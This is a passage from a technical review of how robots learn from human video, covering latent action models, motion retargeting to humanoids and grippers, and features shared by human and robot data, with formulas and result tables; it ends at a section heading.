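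Nikulin and colleagues trained a linear map from codes to actions and measured its error to find out how much of the true action a code contained. LAPO did poorly. Removing the quantisation of its codes solved most of the problem on video without distractors but made almost no difference when distractors were present. They argue that a tight bottleneck can even be harmful when there are distractors, because background changes may explain more of the next frame than the action does.

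Their modified model, LAOM, reduced the error by a factor of eight. It differs from LAPO in four ways, besides the removal of quantisation:

- The inverse model receives frames up to ten steps apart instead of always receiving consecutive ones. This alone doubled the quality of the codes.
- The code has 8,192 numbers instead of 128, which improved quality another 2.5 times.
- The forward model predicts a compact summary of the next frame, so the code no longer has to account for every pixel.
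- Random shifts, rotations and changes of perspective during training make learning more stable.

The larger code helps because it has room for both the action and the background. But the model still doesn't separate them, so a policy trained to predict the code must also predict the background. This is probably why the policies improved much less than the codes. LAOM's policies scored up to twice as high as LAPO's, but only slightly higher than behavioural cloning from scratch on the few trajectories with action labels.

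The usual procedure uses true actions only at the end, to train the decoder. Nikulin and colleagues then used those same labels earlier, requiring the codes to predict the true actions while the model was still learning them. They used labels for no more than 2.5% of the data, or 128 of the 5,000 trajectories. This raised performance 4.2-fold on average, and the resulting policies scored 0.44, where 1 is the score of behavioural cloning with every action labelled. The labels also made short codes workable. Cutting the code to 64 numbers reduced performance by 16% with labels and by 63% without.

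This is strong evidence that a few labels can direct a code towards the right motion, but the labels were the exact commands sent to the body in the video, which footage of a person doesn't include. In another experiment, closer to learning from people, they trained the codes on three of the simulated bodies and used action labels only from the fourth. The labels again helped latent action learning, but the final policies did no better than behavioural cloning from scratch on the labelled data alone.

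### Why more video may not help

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a theoretical reason to expect problems. They divide the world into a state that the agent's actions affect and exogenous noise, such as geese walking in the background, which changes over time regardless of what the agent does. They proved that without such noise, and given video that covers all the relevant states, a program can recover the agent's state by learning to predict future frames. The amount of video it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

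Learning from video without action labels can fail when the video contains exogenous noise. Misra and colleagues describe an image made up of N × N identical mazes, each with an agent moving around in it. The learner will control only one of these agents, but the video doesn't show which, so a representation must include every maze to be sure of including the right one. If each maze can be in 10 configurations, a learner that knew which maze was its own would need to distinguish only 10 states, but one that had to represent nine mazes together would need to distinguish 10⁹. Action labels make the right maze easy to find, because only one agent moves left whenever the label is "left".

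Their theorem covers any method that learns from video alone to sort frames into at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) states, then freezes this sorting and passes only the resulting states to a reinforcement learning algorithm. For every such method, there is a problem on which the final policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, even with more video or more practice using the frozen states. With ε = 0.01, the theorem applies to methods with up to about 17 million states. An algorithm that interacts with the problem directly can still learn it in a polynomial number of attempts.

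Misra and colleagues summarise this by saying that, in the worst case, video needs exponentially more samples than action-labelled data. The theorem covers only compact representations that stay frozen, so it doesn't apply to a robot that keeps adjusting its representation as it practises, or one that has some action labels. Misra and colleagues also expect video to be enough in some easier settings, such as many 3D games, where the player's actions account for most of the changes on screen.

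In one set of experiments, ten coloured diamonds drifted across the screen of a simple navigation game and two shooting games. Representations learned by predicting future frames became less useful, especially in the navigation game and as the diamonds grew. A method trained to judge whether one frame could have followed from another failed completely, probably because it could make that judgment from the diamonds. A method given action labels still worked well.

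Misra and colleagues note that the same lower bound applies to latent actions. In the kitchen, the equivalent of the mazes would be two people at identical counters, each moving a cup. A longer video would only show more of both people. The simplest test is to send a command and watch what moves. A robot could find its own arm this way, but not the demonstrator, who doesn't respond to its commands.

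### Pointing out the agent with a box

In February 2026, Fechner and colleagues replaced action labels with outlines. Their method, MaskLAM, keeps LAPO's inverse and forward models but counts prediction errors only at pixels inside the agent's outline. The forward model isn't penalized for mispredicting the passer-by, so including the passer-by in the code doesn't reduce the counted error. The inverse model still receives the whole image, which matters when the agent's movement depends on something outside the outline, such as the cup in a person's hand or the floor under a runner's feet.

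They tested it on the same four control tasks and on ten tabletop tasks with a simulated robot arm, using background videos that had not appeared in training. The table shows the results with distractors. An action error of 0 means a linear map recovers the true action perfectly from the code, and 1 means it does no better than always giving the average action. Return and success are relative to the expert.

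| Method | Extra help while learning the codes | Action error, control tasks | Return, control tasks | Action error, arm tasks | Success, arm tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | None | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| LAOM with labels | 128,000 true actions | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| MaskLAM | Outlines from SAM 2.1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.83 |

MaskLAM did much better than LAPO on both sets of tasks. On the control tasks, its codes were about as good as those from LAOM with labels, but its policies earned a lower return. Fechner and colleagues think codes trained on true actions may work better once the policy reaches situations the demonstrations didn't cover. All three methods also used true actions at the end to train the decoder.

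The outlines must be around the agent, but they can be imprecise. On the arm tasks, shrinking or expanding them by up to three pixels left MaskLAM's action error below that of every method without labels. SAM 2.1 can't determine which object to outline, so the researchers give it a box around the agent in the first frame, and it follows whatever is inside. In these simulations the agent always starts at a known place in the image, so one fixed box per task works for all of that task's trajectories.

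So 14 boxes provided most of the benefit of 128,000 action labels. This greatly reduces the labeling work, but a person still decided who the agent was. Fechner and colleagues mention that different outlines could in principle yield separate codes for several agents in one video. In the kitchen, a box around the passer-by would produce good codes for the passer-by's walk. The method also relies on everyone starting in the same place, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but unlikely in a collection of home videos.

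### Latent actions from real video of people

Another response is to encode all the changes first and decide later which of them were actions. Nam, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* that video alone gives no principled basis for this decision, because different combinations of actions and outside causes can produce the same change in the scene. A cup may slide because someone pushed it or because someone else bumped the counter. Their model first learns a vocabulary of small local changes, such as an edge shifting, and then combines them into a code. In simulated tasks with distractors, a decoder with 32 labelled trajectories recovered true actions from these codes with much lower error than from LAPO's codes.

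In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) learned codes for actions from ordinary web video, where the camera operator, other people and passing cars may all be moving. They acknowledge that it isn't clear what counts as an action in such footage. The codes captured events such as a man walking into a room, and could be used to transfer that event to a different video. Because the videos had no body in common, the codes mostly described changes at particular places in the image, relative to the camera. Garrido and colleagues then trained a small network to translate known robot actions into these codes. With this network, the model could plan manipulation and navigation tasks about as well as models that had learned from labelled actions. The labelled robot data let the system work out which of the many changes it could represent were the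 robot's own doing, but wouldn't help it choose which person in a crowded video to learn from.

Xiang and colleagues got good results on a real robot without labelling any human actions. They trained a latent action model on 23,300 hours of video from head-worn cameras, then used its codes in place of the hand-tracker labels that had failed at 5,000 hours. With the same amount of robot data each time, the robot succeeded in 63.3% of trials with 1,000 hours of coded video, 80.0% with 3,000 hours, and 85.0% with 5,000 hours.

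Much of the identification happened before the policy learned from these codes. All the footage came from head-worn cameras, and for the coded portion, Xiang and colleagues discarded clips in which camera motion dominated or the hands had little to do with objects. In most of the remaining video, the largest relevant change was a hand moving something. They also trained the model to reproduce optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the image moves. Without this, success on a simulated benchmark fell from 89.3% to 77.8%. However, optical flow directs a model towards movement in general, including that of a passer-by. After the human video, the policy also trained on 250 hours of recordings from the target robot, which connected what it had learned to actual commands.

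Ding and colleagues used labels to separate hand movements from head movements. They trained their model, EgoLAM, so that the wearer's wrist motion could be recovered from the code, with both wrists measured relative to where the head was in the first frame. The forward model receives the head's motion separately, so the code doesn't have to account for the shifting view. If the wearer turns while pushing a cup, the code should describe only the push. After training, the model needs only the two frames.

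One comparison covered eight latent action models trained on the same footage, most of it human. Each model was scored by R², which is 1 if wrist motion can be predicted perfectly from the model's codes and 0 if the prediction is no better than guessing the average. EgoLAM scored 0.53, the next best model 0.43, and a model that learns by reconstructing pixels 0.11. LAOM scored only 0.06, although its codes were good enough to identify the type of human action in 71% of clips. Recognizing that someone is lifting a cup evidently requires much less information than recovering how the hand moved. In a separate comparison, removing the wrist labels lowered EgoLAM's score from 0.56 to 0.35.

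EgoLAM's codes still respond to the camera. When Ding and colleagues warped the second frame to imitate a change of view with nobody moving, the typical change in the code was 77% as large as for a real pair of frames. In simulated robot tasks, policies that first learned to predict EgoLAM's codes succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 51% for behavioural cloning alone. The demonstrations in that test came from robots, so the human video contributed only through the codes. *LD4WAM* (2026) also aligns its codes with real motion, using more than 5,000 hours of human and robot data, and reports strong results on real robots with grippers and with many-fingered hands.

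The best evidence that labels may sometimes be unnecessary comes from *DreamX* (2026), which uses a video-generating model to learn latent actions. Adding action labels during training made little difference to the results. The model's attention maps concentrate on moving hands and grippers in both human and robot videos. When the researchers replaced the latent action codes with zeros, most of the motion disappeared from the generated video while the scene stayed largely the same, so the codes do control movement. But the datasets in this comparison include head-worn recordings of people handling objects, where most of the movement tends to come from the hands. In such footage, a model would attend to the same pixels whether it had learned to detect actions or just any movement. A fairer test would include a second person walking past while the first lifts a cup.

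## Mapping human motion to a robot by hand-written rules

Once a system has found the demonstrator, the most direct way to relate that person's body to the robot's is to specify the correspondence by hand. Retargeting computes robot poses from human poses using an explicit geometric rule or optimisation. Much of the recent work uses the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 m tall. Its roughly human shape makes the rules easier to write.

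### From a video to joint angles

*Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (Allshire, Choi et al., 2025) presents VideoMimic, a system that starts from phone videos of people climbing stairs, sitting down and standing up. It detects the people and fits SMPL, a 3D body model with adjustable shape and joint angles, to each frame. A single camera can't distinguish a small staircase nearby from a large one further away, so VideoMimic uses typical human height to set the scale of the scene. The result is a 3D figure moving over a 3D reconstruction of the stairs or chair.

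The next steps are similar in many systems. *Retargeting Matters* (Araújo, Ze and colleagues, 2025) describes them for General Motion Retargeting (GMR), the method it introduces. A user first matches parts of the human skeleton to parts of the robot, usually the torso, head, legs, feet, arms and hands. The software then puts both bodies in a rest pose and aligns the orientations of the matched parts.

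The robot is smaller than the person, so GMR then scales the motion. For a person of a standard reference height, the target position for each body part is

target = s · (p − p_root) + s_root · p_root,

where p is the part's position in the human motion, p_root is the position of the body's root, usually the pelvis, and s and s_root are scale factors that the user sets. Each part can have its own s, because a robot may have short legs for its height but fairly long arms.

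Poorly chosen scaling factors make the robot's feet slide. During a step, a person's pelvis moves forward over a planted foot. If the pelvis moves 40 cm, and s is 0.7 for the foot while s_root is 0.8, the formula moves the foot's target by (0.8 − 0.7) × 40 = 4 cm, although the person's foot stayed still. Araújo and colleagues traced most of the faults they found in other retargeting methods to scaling.

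With the targets in place, GMR looks for the robot pose q that minimises

Σ w_R ‖R_human ⊖ R_robot(q)‖² + Σ w_p ‖p_target − p_robot(q)‖², subject to q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max.

Here q lists the robot's joint angles together with the position and orientation of its root. The software uses q to calculate where each robot part would be, p_robot(q), and which way it would face, R_robot(q). The symbol ⊖ is the rotation from one orientation to another. The first sum penalises parts that face the wrong way, the second penalises parts in the wrong place, and the limits keep each joint within its range.

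The weights w_R and w_p determine which errors count most. If the robot's forearm is rotated 0.2 radians (about 11°) from the person's, the error adds 0.04 to the first sum before weighting. A hand 3 cm from its target adds only 0.0009 to the second. With equal weights, the hand's error would hardly affect the solution.

GMR solves the problem twice for each frame. The first pass matches the orientations of all the listed parts but the positions of only the hands and feet. The second pass starts from that solution and matches the orientations and positions of all the listed parts, with different weights. GMR uses the result as the starting guess for the next frame. Finally, it shifts the whole motion up or down so that the robot's lowest point touches the ground.

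### Sliding feet and impossible poses

A solver of this kind improves a pose in small steps, and it can stop at one that is far from the best. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Make Tracking Easy* that a simplified version of the objective is non-convex, which makes this possible. The two-link arm described earlier could put its hand in the same place with its elbow bent either way. If the solver picks one bend for one frame and the other for the next, the elbow jumps.

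Araújo and colleagues found sudden jumps in GMR's output, which made the robot's waist twitch during one dance. PHC, an older method, put parts of the robot as much as 60 cm below the ground in another dance. A third method, ProtoMotions, made the robot's legs pass through each other during a run.

The objective also contains no masses or forces, so it does not penalize a posture that would make the robot fall. A person leaning over a counter to reach a cup stays upright because of how their weight is distributed, but a robot in the same posture may topple.

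### Letting a simulator correct the motion

Engineers usually deal with these faults in a second stage, where they use reinforcement learning to train a policy that follows the retargeted motion in a physics simulator. One of VideoMimic's reward terms is exp(−2‖q − q*‖²), where q holds the robot's joint angles and q* those in the retargeted motion. The term equals 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows.

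Suppose the reference puts a foot 2 cm below the floor. The simulator stops the foot at the floor, the policy loses a little reward, and training settles on a motion that keeps the foot in a physically possible position. If the reference leans too far, the robot falls and the attempt ends, so the policy learns to shift its weight. Allshire and colleagues note that following human motion exactly would sometimes break the laws of physics, so they also penalise abrupt commands and unwanted collisions.

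They trained the policy on motion-capture recordings before giving it their 123 videos, because it learned much worse from the noisier video motions alone. They then stopped giving the policy the reference joint angles. The final version receives readings from the robot's own body, a coarse height map of the ground around it, and a direction from a joystick. A real G1 running this policy climbed and descended stairs and sat down on chairs and benches, including in places that weren't in the videos.

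This stage can't undo every error. In *SMR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simulated policies to follow GMR's output. Self-collisions fell from 3.53% to 0.01% of time intervals, but the robot's body landmarks were still about 8 cm from their targets on average. Policies that followed scaled human landmarks directly, without GMR's joint angles, reduced this distance to 2.8 cm. The measure probably favours the second approach, because the targets come from its own scaling rule. Still, a policy can clearly make a motion physically possible without restoring what the retargeting distorted.

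Some newer systems combine the two stages. *ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reference while the policy learns to follow it. If the robot keeps missing a target in the same direction, the system moves that target slightly, within set limits. The system retargeted human motion to two humanoids and a four-legged robot. *ULTRA* (2026) also uses a learned policy as the retargeter, so that the simulator enforces contacts and dynamics from the start.

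### Changing only the retargeting method

Researchers can test how much retargeting affects the final behaviour by training policies identically on the same human motions and changing only the retargeting method. Araújo and colleagues did this with 21 motions lasting from 5 seconds to about 2 minutes. They compared reference motions produced by GMR, PHC and ProtoMotions with those from Unitree, the G1's manufacturer, which has not published its method.

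For 14 of the motions, the policies succeeded in at least 98% of trials whichever method had produced the reference. The faults described above explain some of the exceptions. The policy never succeeded with PHC's dance reference, which went below the ground. With ProtoMotions' reference, in which the legs crossed, the policy completed the run in 20% of trials, compared with 98% for GMR and 100% for Unitree. GMR's twitching waist had little effect in the simulator used for training, where the policy succeeded in 96% of trials, but success fell to 51% in a second simulator with more realistic timing and sensor noise.

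Success also depended on where the reference motion started. In the second simulator, one walk retargeted with GMR succeeded 64% of the time when the reference began at the first frame and 100% of the time when it began seven frames later. Failures caused by a poor starting pose can therefore be mistaken for flaws in the retargeting method.

In these tests the robot touched nothing but the floor. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, worked on motions in which it also handles boxes or climbs onto platforms. Their method joins points on the body to points on nearby objects and the ground, forming a mesh. For each point p, it calculates

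L(p) = p − (the average position of p's neighbours in the mesh),

and chooses the robot pose that changes these offsets least. A hand holding a box has points on the box among its neighbours, so the method tends to keep it at the box's surface. Hard constraints prevent bodies from passing through each other and keep planted feet still.

Matching positions alone can fail badly when the motion involves handling an object. GMR kept the hands in contact with the box for 99% of the required time, the best result of any method, but largely because it often put them inside the box. The robot overlapped with the box or its surroundings for 83% of the motion, with an average maximum depth of 8.5 cm.

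*Unified Motion Retargeting for Humanoids with Learned Point Cloud Correspondence* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed the hand-made list of body parts. Its method, UMR, places a human figure and the robot in the same T-pose and samples points from both surfaces. A small network learns to move the human points onto the robot's surface while keeping neighbouring points together. This takes about 26 seconds, and UMR reuses the resulting pairs of points for every later motion. *Social Humanoid* (2026) presents another retargeting method, for a robot interacting closely with a person.

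The table gives success rates from four sets of tests. In each row, only the source of the reference motion changed. Gu, Zhang and colleagues kept the controller fixed rather than retraining it for each method.

| Task and source | PHC | GMR | VideoMimic | OmniRetarget | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving boxes, Yang and colleagues | 71% | 51% | 4% | 82% | – |
| Climbing and crawling, Yang and colleagues | 53% | 79% | 52% | 95% | – |
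| Carrying objects, Cao and colleagues | – | – | – | 83% | UMR, 99% |
| Using a chair, Cao and colleagues | – | – | – | 80% | UMR, 75% |
| Climbing stairs, Cao and colleagues | – | – | – | 11% | UMR, 44% |
| Close interaction with a person, *Social Humanoid* | 62% | – | – | 81% | 97% |
| 400 whole-body motions, Gu, Zhang and colleagues | – | 90% | – | – | SMR, 97% |

Retargeting clearly affects what a robot can learn, especially when it has to touch things. The ranking of methods is less certain, because each team compared its own method with others and found its own best on most tasks. Some gaps are also small in absolute terms. The figures for climbing and crawling appear to correspond to 18 successes in 19 motions for OmniRetarget and 15 in 19 for GMR.

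Results also depend on the source of the human motion. OmniRetarget did well in Yang and colleagues' terrain tests, which used motion capture, but poorly in Cao and colleagues' stair tests, which used motion reconstructed from AI-generated video. Cao and colleagues suggest that OmniRetarget's rule for detecting planted feet may not suit such data. The rule counts a foot as planted when it moves horizontally at less than 1 cm per second, and noise in the reconstructed motion could easily put a foot on the wrong side of that threshold.

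### From a hand to a gripper

Robots with multi-fingered hands can use similar optimisation. *TopoRetarget* (2026) reports 84.4% success on a dataset of mostly grasping motions. In pen spinning, where contacts change quickly, policies trained on its reference motions succeeded 87.5% of the time, more than 40 percentage points higher than with any other retargeting method tested.

A two-finger gripper has no counterpart for most of the hand, so engineers reduce the hand to a position, an orientation and an opening. *EasyMimic* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm in a system that costs less than $300. A hand tracker locates the person's joints, and the gripper's position follows the midpoint between the middle joint of the thumb and the base of the index finger. Zhang and colleagues rejected the wrist because it is too far from the object, and the fingertips because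 they move relative to each other during fine work. They compute the orientation by fitting a plane to five points on the thumb and index finger.

The opening g depends on the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

g = (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min), limited to values from 0 to 1.

If 1 cm counts as closed and 9 cm as open, fingertips 5 cm apart give g = 0.5, and the gripper opens halfway.

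Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on human videos converted in this way, together with a small number of robot demonstrations. It averaged 0.88 over four tabletop tasks, where 1 means completing every stage. Policies trained on robot data alone scored 0.26 with 10 demonstrations per task and 0.51 with 20. These averages are rough because they come from ten attempts per task. The comparison measures the benefit of adding human data as a whole, so it doesn't show that this point on the hand is the best one to follow.

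### Replacing the arm in the video

A policy trained on images of human hands may fail when its camera shows a gripper. EasyMimic uses a simple remedy. It draws a 3D model of the hand over the real one in random colours, so that the policy can't rely on skin colour or texture.

Other systems edit a robot into the human video. *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in work by Lepert and colleagues (2025) that includes the system Phantom. Software removes the person from each frame, fills in the background, and overlays a simulated robot, so the edited video looks roughly like a recording of a robot doing the task.

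Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LIDEA*, used this procedure to make nearly 5 million pairs of human and robot frames. They fitted a gripper to the person's fingertips, calculated the arm angles that would put the gripper there, erased the person and drew in the robot. They criticise training a policy directly on such footage because the editing takes a lot of computing, leaves visible flaws and doesn't preserve 3D geometry. Instead, they used the pairs to train a vision network to produce matching representations of human and robot images. For the 3D input, they replaced both the person and the robot with the same virtual gripper. They report that human demonstrations could replace up to 80% of the robot demonstrations.

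Li and colleagues consider the overlays too unrealistic and generate the whole robot video with a diffusion model. The model uses two codes. The task code comes from a text description, the hand's motion and the paths of the objects, and the body code comes from a still picture of the hand or gripper. During training, the system reconstructs each video from that video's own two codes. To translate a human video, it combines the video's task code with the body code from a picture of the robot. The output is a visual plan, and something else must supply the joint commands to carry it out.

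### What the engineers decided

In GMR and ReActor, the user decides which body parts correspond. ReActor's user does this even for the four-legged robot, as the experimenters may have done for the dolphins' tails. UMR doesn't need a list of matching parts, but someone still has to put both bodies in the same T-pose. That pose provides most of the correspondence by placing the robot's arms where the person's arms are, but a single arm bolted to a table has no obvious T-pose.

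Engineers also choose what counts as a good match. GMR's weights set the balance between posture and position, while OmniRetarget's mesh builds in the assumption that nearby objects matter. Yang and colleagues changed the criterion for one difficult motion, a backflip off a wall. A human foot can bend to keep its grip on the wall, but the G1's foot is rigid and has to lie flatter against it. They removed foot orientation from the reward and allowed larger position errors, so the policy could learn how to move the foot without having to copy the human's. The real robot then completed the flip in all five attempts.

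For grippers, Zhang and colleagues decided that the thumb and index finger matter most in a grasp. That suits picking up a toy duck, but if someone lifts a mug by hooking a finger through its handle, the distance between the two fingertips may be little help in deciding how the gripper should hold it. In the edited videos, engineers chose to remove the arm as part of the demonstrator's body and keep the cup as part of the task.

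None of these systems needs to infer the person's goal. A tracking policy is rewarded for reproducing the motion, regardless of its purpose, and when VideoMimic's robot climbs a staircase, a person with a joystick chooses where it goes.

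## Learning a representation shared by human and robot

With retargeting, an engineer decides which parts of the two bodies correspond. A neural network can do some of this work instead. It learns to convert images or movements into numbers, called features, that are similar whether a person or a robot is lifting a cup. A program can then apply what it learns from the person's features to the robot's.

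Researchers have two main ways to learn features shared by human and robot. They can add a term to the training loss penalising features that reveal whether the image shows a human or a robot. Or they can train a large model on many tasks and robots, mix in human data, and check whether the features overlap without that penalty.

### A game between two networks

Stadie and colleagues took the first approach in 2017. They built on generative adversarial imitation learning, a first-person method in which two neural networks compete. One is the learner's policy. The other, the discriminator, receives a state s and outputs D(s), the probability that the state came from the learner and not from the expert. The learner's reward is

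r(s) = −log D(s).

A state with a D of 0.9 looks like the learner's own clumsy behaviour and gets a reward of 0.11, while a state with a D of 0.2 looks more like the expert's and gets 1.61. The learner practises until it visits more high-reward states, then the discriminator trains again on the new behaviour, and the two steps repeat. Ideally, D ends up at 0.5 everywhere because the learner's states have become indistinguishable from the expert's. Nobody has to write a reward function or list the features that matter.

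The game fails when the expert and the learner are in different environments. In one of Stadie and colleagues' tasks, moving the camera changed the background from mostly grey to about 30% black. A discriminator could then separate the two sets of images perfectly by checking a few background pixels. D would be close to 1 for every image of the learner, and the reward would be close to 0 whether or not the learner's arm reached its target, so the reward would not help the learner find out how to move.

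### Hiding the environment

Stadie and colleagues therefore divided the discriminator into a feature extractor, which turns each image into features, and a class classifier, which uses the features to predict whether the behaviour is the expert's. They added a domain classifier, which uses the same features to predict which environment the image came from. They wanted features that are useful to the class classifier but useless to the domain classifier.

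Both classifiers train in the usual way, by reducing their own errors. Training also sends a gradient back from each classifier to the feature extractor, indicating how its weights should change to reduce that classifier's error. On the way back from the domain classifier, the program flips the gradient's sign, so the feature extractor changes in whatever direction makes the domain classifier worse. The rule for its weights θ is

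θ ← θ − η (∂L_class/∂θ − λ ∂L_domain/∂θ),

where L_class and L_domain are the errors of the two classifiers, η is the size of each step, and λ sets how much weight the second aim gets. Researchers call this technique domain confusion.

Suppose strengthening a feature for background darkness reduces the class error by 0.3 and the domain error by 0.9. With λ = 0.1, the net benefit is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, so training keeps the feature. With λ = 1, the net benefit is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, so training correctly removes it. A feature for the position of the arm's tip might reduce the class error by 0.5 and, because the two arms have different lengths, the domain error by 0.2. Training keeps this feature at λ = 1 but removes it at λ = 3, where the net benefit is −0.1. In the experiments, a low λ led to slower learning and features that still depended on the environment. A high λ destroyed information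 so quickly that the method could not recover an accurate reward.

The method also needs recordings of failure. If all the expert's runs came from one environment and all the learner's attempts came from the other, the labels "expert" and "expert's environment" would apply to exactly the same images, so removing all information about the environment would also remove all information about expertise. Stadie and colleagues therefore recorded both an expert and a non-expert in the expert's environment. In the kitchen, someone would have to film a person failing to put the cup on the rack.

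The class classifier receives features from two images, four time steps apart, because a single image can be ambiguous. A point far from its target may be moving the wrong way or may simply have started far away.

### Three simulated tasks

Stadie and colleagues tested the method in a physics simulator, using two versions of each of three tasks and images of only 50 × 50 pixels. In one task, a point moves to a target on a plane. In another, an arm with two joints reaches for a target. For both tasks, the two versions differed in target colour and by about 40° in camera angle, and the arm also differed in length. In the third task, balancing a pole, only the pole's colour changed.

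The method learned reasonable policies for all three tasks, although training was unstable at first. Domain confusion was essential in every task, while the second image improved results only marginally. First-person imitation did better, as expected, since it had demonstrations from the right viewpoint, but the third-person method was competitive with it. A policy trained on first-person data and moved to the other environment failed badly. The final reward fell as the difference in camera angle grew, fairly steadily for the point and more erratically for the arm.

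When Stadie and colleagues changed the camera angle in the pole task, the method failed. They explain that the scene contains no target, so features that don't depend on the environment carried too little information. If a camera tilts, an upright pole looks like a leaning one. To balance the pole, a learner most needs its angle in the image, but that angle also reveals which camera recorded it, so domain confusion penalises it.

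These tasks involved large differences in viewpoint but only small differences in body. The learner also found its own actions by trial and error in the simulator, so the method never had to translate the expert's actions into the learner's. For a person and a robot at a kitchen counter, a more serious weakness is that the domain classifier compares the two sets of images only as wholes, so features that match a person reaching for a cup with a robot putting one down could confuse it just as much as features that match the same action in both.

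Some later methods use actions to match human examples with robot examples. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, by Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026), describes one of these, EgoBridge, which trains features to be similar when the human and robot actions are similar. EgoBridge therefore needs a way to compare a hand's movement with a gripper's before training starts.

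### Human data as one more robot

Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, left out the special loss. They started with π0.5, a VLA already trained on data from many robots, homes and tasks, and fine-tuned it on an even mixture of human data and robot data from the most similar task. The human half came from people wearing head cameras, with 3 hours of recordings for each of three tasks and 5 hours for a fourth. For both halves, the model learned to predict the next short run of movements and a phrase for the current subtask, such as "pick up the spice bottle".

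Each test depended on something that only the human data covered. In the egg task, for example, the robot data included packing eggs into cartons, but only the human data included sorting them by colour. The table gives the results with and without the human data, along with a failure analysis from the later conference version. In that analysis, Kareer and colleagues distinguished reasoning failures, such as putting an object in the wrong place, from dexterity failures, such as missing a grasp.

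| Task | Covered only by human data | Score, robot data only | Score, with human data | Reasoning failures | Dexterity failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filling a spice rack | The test kitchen | 32% | 71% | 39% → 6% | 29% → 23% |
| Tidying a dresser | The test bedroom | 25% | 50% | 62% → 23% | 12% → 26% |
| Clearing a table | New kinds of object | 53% | 63% | 39% → 13% | 61% → 65% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% | 52% → 50% | 43% → 15% |

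The scores for the spice rack and dresser are success rates. The table-clearing score is the share of nine objects that the robot put in the right container, and the egg score is sorting accuracy. Random sorting would get about half the eggs right, so the robot-only policy had learned almost nothing about sorting. The policy trained with human data placed four more of the twelve eggs correctly on average.

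Each experiment had 20 to 40 trials. A success rate near 50% over that many trials has a standard error of 8 to 11 percentage points, so the spice-rack gain is clearly more than chance, while the dresser gain is less certain.

In three of the tasks, the human data mostly improved the robot's choice of what to do. Reasoning failures fell by more than half, but dexterity failures changed little or became more common, perhaps because the robot got further into the task before failing. In the egg task, the robot fumbled far fewer eggs but had almost as many reasoning failures as before. That is hard to reconcile with the better sorting accuracy, unless one misplaced egg was enough for a whole run to count as a failure.

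Some knowledge of movement did transfer. When clearing the table and sorting eggs, the robot did not use the stage that predicts subtasks, so the gains had to come from better prediction of movements. For the other two tasks, Kareer and colleagues tried giving the human data to only one stage or the other, and the robot did worse in both cases than when both stages had the data. When only the subtask stage had it, the movement stage sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by picking up a bottle that was already on the rack's tray. When only the movement stage had it, the subtask stage kept repeating that instruction long after the robot had picked up the bottle.

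The conference version adds a harder task, in which the robot sorts tools into two compartments of a toolbox and latches the lids. The robot data contained the individual movements, but only the human data showed them combined in this way. Adding the human data raised the score by 59 percentage points.

Kareer and colleagues also compared the human data with data from robots. For the eggs and the dresser, human data worked nearly as well as a similar amount of data from the target robot. For clearing the table, the score was 25% with human data and 65% with data from the target robot. Data from a different model of robot arm also helped with clearing the table, but less than data from the target robot did, so in this respect the human data was like data from another robot with a different body.

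### What broad robot training changed

To find out why this worked, Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions of the model that had seen less varied robot data before fine-tuning. One had no robot pre-training. Others had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the combinations of scene and task for the target robots, and the last had also trained on other kinds of robot. They fine-tuned each version with and without human data and measured the benefit of the human data as the difference in score.

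With 0% or 25% of the robot pre-training, human data brought no benefit. At 75% and 100% the gains were significant, and adding other kinds of robot increased them further. On the dresser task, human data did not help at up to 50% and may even have done harm. In egg sorting, more varied pre-training soon stopped improving policies fine-tuned only on robot data, but it kept improving those also fine-tuned on human data. More varied robot experience evidently improved the model's ability to use the human examples as well as its performance on the tasks.

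In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), Physical Intelligence added human data only during fine-tuning and used the same human data for every version, so the differences between versions must come from the earlier robot training.

Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied training leads a model to represent what different bodies have in common. As evidence, they passed human and robot images through the fine-tuned models, averaged the features for each example, and plotted the results with t-SNE. This method maps high-dimensional data to two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together. The human and robot points formed separate groups in models without robot pre-training, and overlapped more as pre-training became more varied. Models with more overlap also gained more from human data.

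This evidence is suggestive, but a t-SNE plot can distort the distances between groups, and pre-training could increase both overlap and transfer without one causing the other. Kareer and colleagues note that the averaged features correspond roughly to the task, so their overlap could mean that the model represents egg sorting similarly whoever is doing it, without having matched a hand's movements to a gripper's.

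*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the separation between human and robot features by dividing the distance between their averages by the typical spread within each group. If the averages are 2 units apart, the separation is 2 when the spread is 1, but only 0.5 when the spread is 4. The study compared a VLA with a world-action model, which predicts future video as well as actions. With more human data, the separation fell in the VLA but showed no consistent decline in the world-action model.

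Both models nevertheless got better at predicting robot movements with more human data. On recordings from a real two-armed robot, the error in predicting wrist position fell by 20.2% for the VLA and 18.8% for the world-action model. Yuan and colleagues suggest that predicting video may force a model to distinguish hands from grippers. Their experiment doesn't directly test the earlier explanation, because they varied the human data, whereas Kareer and colleagues varied the robot data. Still, a model can apparently learn from human data without its overall human and robot features becoming more similar.

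### How much alignment Kareer and colleagues supplied

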